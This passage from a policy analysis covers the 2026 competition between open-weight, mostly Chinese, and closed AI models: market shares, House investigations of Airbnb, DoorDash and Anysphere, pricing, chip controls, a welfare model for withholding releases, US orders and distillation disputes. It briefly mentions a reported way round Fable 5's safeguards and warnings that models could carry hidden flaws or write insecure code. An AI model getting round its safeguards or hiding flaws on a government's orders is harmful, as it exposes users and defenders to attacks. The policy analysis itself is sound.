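The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the fall from 55 to 33 per cent. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026) cites CNBC for the 46 per cent figure, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the July figure. CNBC and Bloomberg may have counted different weeks or different customers. By either figure, the share of Chinese models was much higher than a year earlier, when it was below 10 per cent.

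These shares are easy to misread, mainly because OpenRouter counts tokens, not revenue. If open models have 60 per cent of the tokens and closed ones cost six times as much per token, open models receive only 20 per cent of the spending. Free promotions also raise token counts, as Dataconomy reports happened with MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model. By the end of 2025, programming accounted for more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter, so the shares are weak evidence of how lawyers or hospitals choose a model.

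OpenRouter's data also leave out most of the market. They understate the use of closed models by excluding ChatGPT subscriptions and companies that buy directly from Anthropic, and the use of open models by excluding those that companies run on their own machines. Nobody has good figures for this private use, because companies don't have to report their use of models they have downloaded.

Ramp, a company that handles business spending, has data on a broader group of firms. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1 per cent of the Ramp customers who paid for AI in July 2026 were paying a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. Ramp's data probably misses firms that run open models on ordinary rented machines, but it suggests that the shift to open models, though big on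 OpenRouter, was small among American businesses as a whole.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

On 20 November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The committees spent seven months on the report and obtained documents and briefings from three companies. Uren (2026) writes in Lawfare that all three told the committees they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

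Of the three cases, Anysphere's most clearly shows an open model reducing a company's dependence on closed labs. Anysphere makes the programming tool Cursor and built its own coding model on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Without open models, it would have to train a model from scratch or buy from competitors such as Anthropic, which sells its own programming tool, Claude Code.

Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that its chief executive had called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the House committees investigating it that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". But *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Airbnb told CNBC it mainly used American models and that its use of Chinese ones was "limited". The investigation gives Airbnb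 a reason to play down its use of Qwen, so that use may be larger than it admits.

DoorDash gave lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, an open model. Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash's research lab had found both Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 to be better and less expensive than the older Anthropic models it had relied on. Fable 5 is a closed model, so open models aren't the only reason prices fall.

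The committees chose these companies because they were known to use Chinese models, so the cases don't show how common such use is. The report warns that spending data from services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" that use. That may be right, but the committees want Congress to act against Chinese models, and wider use would strengthen their case.

In a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the two chairmen accepted that companies may want "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". The chairmen were trying to reduce the use of Chinese models, so they had no reason to exaggerate the advantage of having alternatives.

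The report also says that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That figure is the widest gap, and Uren notes that the committees didn't calculate what it costs a company to run a model itself. A company that runs a model itself avoids the host's charges but has to pay for machines and engineers.

### Prices at the frontier and prices for routine work

The closed labs' revenue does not appear to have suffered in 2026, as it should have if open models were taking their most valuable business. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. In late September 2026 Axios, citing anonymous sources, put it near $70 billion. In August Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and the venture investor Tunguz (2026) wrote that Anthropic was about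 to report its first profitable quarter.

This growth shows that open models had not already turned AI into a commodity that earns its makers almost nothing. Open models could still have lowered prices, since a lab that halves its price and sells five times as much earns two and a half times as much. The closed labs might also have grown faster without Kimi and GLM.

Prices are better evidence, but the gap between open and closed models depends on which ones are compared. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says that GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models in June 2026 at about a fifth of the cost. In July, Tunguz compared the most capable open models with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90 per cent less, but the median model cost only about 15 per cent less. That median may be slightly off, because his post counts Meta's Muse Spark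 as open although Meta had kept its weights private. Still, customers who wanted a top open model often saved much less than the famous ratios of 30 to one suggest.

A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs expensive machines to run even when its weights are free, so competition between hosts can't push the price below the cost of those machines for long.

Many companies therefore use both kinds of model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes businesses that use cheap models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and expensive ones for their hardest problems. An AI investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests, leaving 5 per cent to OpenAI or Anthropic. Those remaining requests could still be very profitable.

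Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, gave a similar account at a conference in Helsinki in November. According to Inc. Russia, Zhao said a start-up might sensibly launch with an expensive model because that is less risky. But with 10,000 to 100,000 users, its monthly AI bill could reach $10,000 to $100,000, and adapting a cheaper model would start to save money. Fireworks profits when companies make that switch, but plenty of customers agree with the reasoning, since its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in July. The comparison should use the cost per finished task, because a cheaper model that needs three attempts may not save money.

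The same article reports that in November Anthropic priced API access to Claude Fable 5.2 at 20 per cent below the previous version. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, so competition from open models is a plausible reason. But Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google, and it may have found a cheaper way to run the model. An economist could try to separate these causes by checking whether closed models fall in price more after an open model matches them than closed models that remain unmatched.

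The most likely answer for now is that open models limit how long a lab can charge a high price for a given level of ability, and do less to limit the price of the newest model. In a comparison up to December 2026, the engineer Sebastian Raschka found that most leading open models were two to six months behind closed models at release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). During those months, a closed lab's main competitors are other closed labs. Afterwards, customers satisfied with the older level of ability can get it from many hosts.

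This gives a rough idea of what a restriction would be worth to a closed lab. If open models are four months behind and a law delays their release by three months for testing, the lab faces no open competitor for seven months instead of four, or 75 per cent longer. A law that applied only to the most capable models would leave the cheap ones alone, so it would hardly affect Airbnb's customer support. The labs would gain most in difficult work such as advanced programming, where customers pay the highest prices. Models that are good at advanced programming also tend to be good at hacking, so the open releases that most threaten the labs' profits are often the ones with the strongest safety argument for restriction.

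### Chips and cloud

Anyone who runs an open model still has to pay for computing. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run large models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out well over half of the world's cloud computing. Even when competition pushes the price of an open model down to its hosts' costs, those costs include whatever markup the chip maker and the cloud company can charge.

Open models may even increase the profits of companies that sell chips and computing. A customer with $100 to spend on AI might spend $60 on a closed lab's model and $40 on the computing needed to run it. If the model is free, the customer can spend all $100 on computing. Axios reports that Nvidia is expanding Nemotron, its own family of open models, because it expects adaptable AI to increase chip sales. The July letter in favour of open weights, which Microsoft hosts on its website, includes the phrase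 "encouraging competition", but competition between AI models does not reduce the market power of Microsoft or Nvidia.

The largest cloud companies could also become gatekeepers. A company that hosts open models on machines rented from Google is paying a company that sells its own closed models. If Google raised the rent, the host could move to Amazon or Microsoft, but it would have few other options. Publishing weights thus weakens one possible monopoly but leaves a different group of large companies in control of the machines needed to run the models.

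The need for computing power also limits who can train a competitive model. The ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry* estimated in 2025 that the United States would need several clusters of at least 10,000 advanced chips to lead in open models. Penghui Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, suggests that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as foreign ones. That would let more developers compete, but hardly any universities or small start-ups. Chinese developers also face hardware shortages. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that a lack of fast memory will limit China's 2026 output of its leading AI chips to around 250,000 to 300,000.

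### Who pays for the next open model?

When hosting companies sell access to an open model for little more than the cost of computing, its developer has to fund the next one from other sources, so the supply of open models depends on how long that funding lasts.

Published weights let customers keep using a model they already have, but they don't guarantee a competitor to next year's closed models. Meta funded Llama with advertising revenue, then turned to a closed model in April 2026. Customers could still use Llama, but it was falling further behind. Meta's return to open releases in August helped, though it has now changed course twice and may do so again.

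By then most developers had moved to Chinese models. The ATOM Project found that Llama's share of newly adapted models on Hugging Face fell from nearly 50 per cent in autumn 2024 to 15 per cent in 2025, while Qwen's rose above 40 per cent. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab publish weights, but Uren thinks their models aren't as good as the Chinese ones.

According to the House committees, the leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. If so, their prices are low partly because they are willing to lose money, not only because their engineering is efficient. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also describes the long-term viability of their business plans as uncertain. A closed lab that is losing customers today still faces real competition, but the subsidies make it less certain that this competition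 will last.

The committees say that some developers have begun to charge fees through their licences, which could weaken the price mechanism. Moonshot, for example, could use its licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro to refuse some larger hosts or to charge them a fee, which they would pass on to their customers. The weights would still be public, but Moonshot would regain some control over who sells the model and at what price.

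### Many users and few developers

Supporters of open models often point to how many people use and adapt them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. This is good evidence that Qwen is useful, but much weaker evidence of competition, because Alibaba decides whether to release another Qwen model that others can adapt.

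Suppose 20 hosts each have 5 per cent of a market, and they all sell models from the same two developers, each of which supplies half the market. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, the hosts score 500, which is very low, and the developers score 5,000, which is very high. Competition among the hosts will keep prices down as long as both developers keep publishing their models. If one stops, every host will depend on the other.

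Companies that build products on open models also depend on someone else to train those models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that closed labs will build only a limited number of specialised products around their models, whereas anyone can build one around an open model. This benefits customers with unusual needs. But Anysphere still needed Moonshot to train Kimi K2.5, and when that model becomes outdated it will need someone to supply a new one. Anysphere has more choice than it would if every model were closed, but it isn't an independent developer of frontier models.

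The market for open models is more competitive than in the example of two developers. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, five separate companies with their own open models. If one of them closed its next model, customers could switch to the other four, which makes it harder for the companies to raise prices together. But all five are Chinese, so one government could stop them all from publishing. The House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

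## Can one country's restrictions work across borders?

The usual argument against national limits on open weights is that developers in other countries can release similar models. If the United States forbade Meta to publish a powerful model and China's Moonshot published a similar one four months later, the law would delay attackers by four months and send Meta's users to a Chinese supplier. If Moonshot's model were already out, the law would not delay anyone. The argument is mostly right for American open models in 2026, because the most capable downloadable models were already Chinese.

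The argument is weaker for a model more capable than any already available to download. If OpenAI wanted to publish the weights of its best model, a law blocking the release could keep them from attackers until a foreign developer caught up, which seems to take about four to seven months for hacking capabilities. Defenders can fix a lot of software in that time. Rival governments may also hold back similarly capable models, since a pathogen designed with a Chinese model could kill people in China too.

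### Who has to wait?

The value of a delay depends on whom it holds up. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, imagines a lab with a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and three groups who might use it:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, can find substitutes. They might steal weights, distil a closed model or use a foreign release.
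- Opportunistic adversaries have few such options and use whatever is free and easy.
- Defenders, such as volunteer software maintainers, can also find substitutes, but often more slowly.

The lab can keep the model closed, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any. Commey ranks these policies by their effect on social welfare:

*W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I*

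b is the benefit per year, including privacy and competition, and H is the harm per year. I is a one-time loss, mainly from being unable to recall published copies, and ρ makes later years count for less. H includes misuse by opportunists and harm that grows with the gap between what sophisticated adversaries and defenders can do. Defenders close more of that gap when many different organisations have the model, because each looks after different software.

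Each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute, at a rate of λ per year. Publishing the model raises a group's expected capability at time t by

*q × e^(−λt)*

where q is the model's usefulness to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. Commey's starting rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would have found a substitute anyway. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it therefore adds more to the defenders. But opportunists, who would have found almost no substitutes, gain nearly the full benefit of the model.

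Withholding a model therefore mainly delays opportunistic attackers, but when attackers are resourceful it mainly delays defenders. The criminal gangs Hinton mentions could be either, depending on how easily they can trick a closed model or rent computers to run a foreign one.

| Policy | Welfare at the starting values | Share of 2,048 combinations where it is best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
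| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.07 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Publication with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Closed | −1.46 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publication with few safeguards | −1.96 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey varied thirteen inputs to get these shares. Keeping the model closed did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated adversaries were slow to find substitutes. It was the best option in only 2.5 per cent of combinations in the quarter with the least misuse, compared with 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most.

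All the inputs are guesses, as Commey acknowledges, so the shares aren't probabilities. Nobody has measured how quickly attackers or defenders find substitutes, how many attackers would be capable only with a free model, or how much protection wider access would provide. The one-time loss matters a great deal for biology. At the starting values, raising it from 0.38 to about 0.73 would make a closed model better than immediate publication with safeguards. The main set of combinations stops at 0.65, and a release that might contribute to a pandemic could warrant a far higher value.

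Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitutes independently, but when Moonshot publishes weights, everybody gets them on the same day. Under his formula and starting rates, with a closed model, sophisticated adversaries would have the capability for about 67 days longer than defenders, counting later days for less. If a foreign open model arrived after four months on average, the difference would fall to about 5 days, because the release would end the wait for both groups.

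Foreign releases reduce the value of a long head start more than that of a short one. With the same starting values, selected defenders who get the model a year early have a 70 per cent chance of putting protection in place before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. Adding the foreign model cuts this to 39 per cent. With a 30-day head start, the chance falls only from 18 to 16 per cent.

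### The orders of June 2026

The Trump administration at first favoured open models. According to Commey, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported them, along with wider access to computing power and exports of American AI technology to allies. The plan also called for stronger enforcement of limits on chip exports.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let the government review their most advanced models up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. But about two weeks later, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Amodei to withdraw the models, and he refused because he thought the flaw was too narrow to justify withdrawing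 them.

The controls were meant to stop foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic said it couldn't identify foreign users, or foreign employees of American companies, in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Meanwhile, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-vetted American organisations.

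The first frontier models that the US government took off the market were American and closed. It could act quickly because one company controlled every copy. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in the same month, and an American order could not affect the copies that people had already downloaded.

The orders also made closed models look less reliable. Dawn quotes Haitham Mengad, whose start-up makes AI tools for music, as saying that losing Fable 5 made him see open models as an alternative. But the big closed labs' falling share of use on OpenRouter is poor evidence that the orders drove customers away, because Dawn measured the fall from January to June and the orders came only in the last few weeks of that period. Closed models were also getting more expensive to use, and GLM-5.2 gave customers a cheap replacement at about the same time.

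Price and performance therefore probably explain most of the shift. The orders may have had more effect on companies' backup plans, which barely appear in usage figures until something goes wrong. Tracking the customers who left Anthropic in June could help separate the causes. Unlike those who left to save money, customers who left because of the orders had a reason to return once the models came back.

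### The proposed ban on Chinese models

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The model was still hard to run, because the company recommended at least 64 AI chips. But it unsettled investors who had counted on a long American lead, and there were soon reports that some officials wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese open models.

Amodei objected that the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Commey's formula suggests that a ban could even help attackers, because it would take the foreign model away from defenders who obey the law and leave it with everyone else. In the earlier example, sophisticated adversaries' extra time with the capability would rise from 5 days to about 263. That exaggerates the effect, since many American companies could use a closed model instead. But when Hugging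 Face investigated the July break-in, the closed models refused to help, and a ban would have outlawed the Chinese model it used instead.

The best argument for a ban concerns the companies that use the models. The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's China committee compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which rural carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Taxpayers later spent billions of dollars removing it. The committees also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A model could write insecure code even when it runs on a company's own machines. This is a good reason to keep an untested model out of a power station, but a much weaker reason to stop a restaurant from using one to translate its menu.

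In the newsletter post *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes a narrow approach that includes limits on government purchases and support for American open models. Zhou says that by mid-October Washington hadn't imposed a general ban on the Chinese models or put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named on it.

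### The August framework

The White House finished its voluntary review framework in early August. It reportedly covers only closed models whose hacking ability reaches a classified threshold. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that open models, including Chinese ones, are exempt however capable they are.

Politico and Bloomberg each reported the exemption from their own sources. Politico's account is *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Bloomberg's, published by The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, relies on unnamed people familiar with a meeting on 4 August. The White House had no immediate comment, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. It has said only that it discussed a framework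 with OpenAI and Anthropic and doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret on 10 September. The exemption is therefore likely but not officially confirmed.

For Chinese models, the exemption probably makes little difference. The US government cannot make Moonshot hand over a model 30 days early, and American testers can download the weights once they are public, as CAISI has done. The exemption matters more for American open models, because the government could ask Meta for early access and learn of a danger in time for Meta to withhold the weights.

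The framework also fits badly with the theory that regulation protects closed labs, because it covers only closed labs. Amodei had wanted the government to test both open and closed models. But the framework's secrecy may still help the largest companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that those companies saw the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. A start-up planning a closed model would have to guess what the government was looking for, and open developers would be unprepared if the rules later covered them.

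### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote the use of American open models. It would also require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", according to *GT Voice*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Congress "advanced" the bill on 1 September. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) uses the same word, which may refer to just a committee vote.

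Committee approval doesn't guarantee a floor vote. On 17 September, Saxena reported that eleven bills from a separate AI package had cleared their committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Like the FRONTIER Act, Evans's bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before January 2027.

Global Times is partly right to accuse the bill of double standards. An American open model that can break into a browser is as useful to a criminal as a Chinese one, so a warning about hacking ability should cover both. The risk that a developer hid a flaw in a model on a government's orders is a better reason to treat foreign models differently. Companies would learn about risks under the bill, but it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing or downloading a model, so it does more for American developers' sales than for safety.

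### Copying through the API

A closed model's abilities can spread across borders without its weights, because a developer abroad can train its own model on the closed model's answers, a technique called distillation, and publish the result. Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distillation in February 2026. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation and of illegally obtaining Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

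VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that both big closed labs later made new accusations. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). OpenAI linked part of another attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design.

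Both sides could be partly right. The closed labs are well placed to detect copying because they have records of who used their models. But those records can't show how much copying contributed to a finished model. Outsiders would need the labs' records to check the accusation, and Moonshot's training data to check the denial.

As the July letter argued, distillation is a normal technique. Labs routinely use their own large models to train smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Neither the letter nor Amodei's statement explains in detail what governments should do about that.

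Closed labs would gain the most from enforcement, and customers who like cheap Chinese models would lose. Meta could gain if the government stopped only foreign copying, which may be why Zuckerberg wants looser rules for American developers. Enforcement could also give defenders more time. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. If he is right, stopping distillation would widen the American lead in every kind of model, including harmless ones.

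Enforcing the rules only against Chinese companies might not be enough, because the House committees found that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. Anthropic has also tried technical defences. According to Zhou, in October it stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could reveal the model's reasoning.

These defences offer a rough test of the accusations, because models that depended on copying should now improve more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, compared with three to six months in September. But Washington tightened the chip rules at about the same time, so a slowdown could have either cause. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation mostly affects updates to existing models, while limits on computing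 power mostly affect long training runs for new flagship models. If the updates disappoint well before the flagship models are late, distillation was probably important.

### Chips as an alternative

Amodei would rather restrict chips than business use of Chinese models. In his statement on Anthropic's website, he argues that without American chips, China can't train more powerful models than the United States because it makes too few advanced chips itself. Unlike a ban on open weights, chip controls could slow the secret military model that he fears most. They could also delay dangerous open models from developers who don't have to obey American law.

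American policy on chips hasn't been consistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit this, and some data centres that already provide the service will need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. VOA cites reports that the rule may delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The reports also say that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas computing.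 These reports come from unnamed people, and new models are often late for other reasons.

A rule that doubled the time between Moonshot's flagships would delay dangerous open models more than any release limit in American law, and it would not need Moonshot's consent. But it would delay a model for translating medical records as much as one for hacking hospitals. It also wouldn't stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model it had already trained, whatever happened to the lab's supply of chips.

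The effect may not last either. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips, and Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for showing whether those chips can support long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the controls could eventually leave China less dependent on foreign suppliers. The controls are therefore more useful if defenders repair their systems during the delay.

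### Limits from Beijing

The argument that publication will move abroad depends on someone there continuing to publish. China's government has encouraged this. Its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan called for cross-border open-source communities and the free flow of non-sensitive technical resources. Global Times contrasts this "open, inclusive" approach with Washington's.

On 16 October 2026, however, two Chinese ministries proposed export licences for the weights of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

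- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations. By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level, which California also uses.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Only four Chinese models had reached this size, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure, which could be general ability, safety or even how much people use it.

The draft rule doesn't cover weights that are already public. ChinaTalk noted that this gave developers a reason to publish large models before the rule became final. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is over the parameter limit, while the ministries were still taking comments. The timing fits that incentive, though Moonshot may have planned to publish then anyway.

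*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry describes the controls as targeted and limited. Foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services through apps and APIs. This is close to the arrangement American closed labs prefer. Chinese developers could sell access to their best models but would need permission to give them away.

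Some Chinese companies had already become more cautious by November. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be able to do real harm in both hacking and biology. These companies compete with American labs and gain nothing from exaggerating the danger of their own products, although they have to satisfy Beijing.

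Beijing's motives seem mixed. ChinaTalk thinks the limits on large models are mainly meant to protect Chinese technology, while other parts of the draft are about security. The motive matters less to people worried about criminals than whether the weights stay private. But the proposal would do little to reassure people worried about the Chinese state, since Beijing could keep a powerful hacking model for itself while stopping companies from exporting it. The shared interest in restrictions is stronger in biology, because no government could count on keeping a pandemic away from its own people. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China on AI and biological weapons may be possible for this reason.

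An agreement not to publish certain models would be fairly easy to check, because anyone could see a violation and test the weights. It would be much harder to check an agreement not to train them, which is the one that would address Amodei's fear of a model built in secret for the Chinese army.
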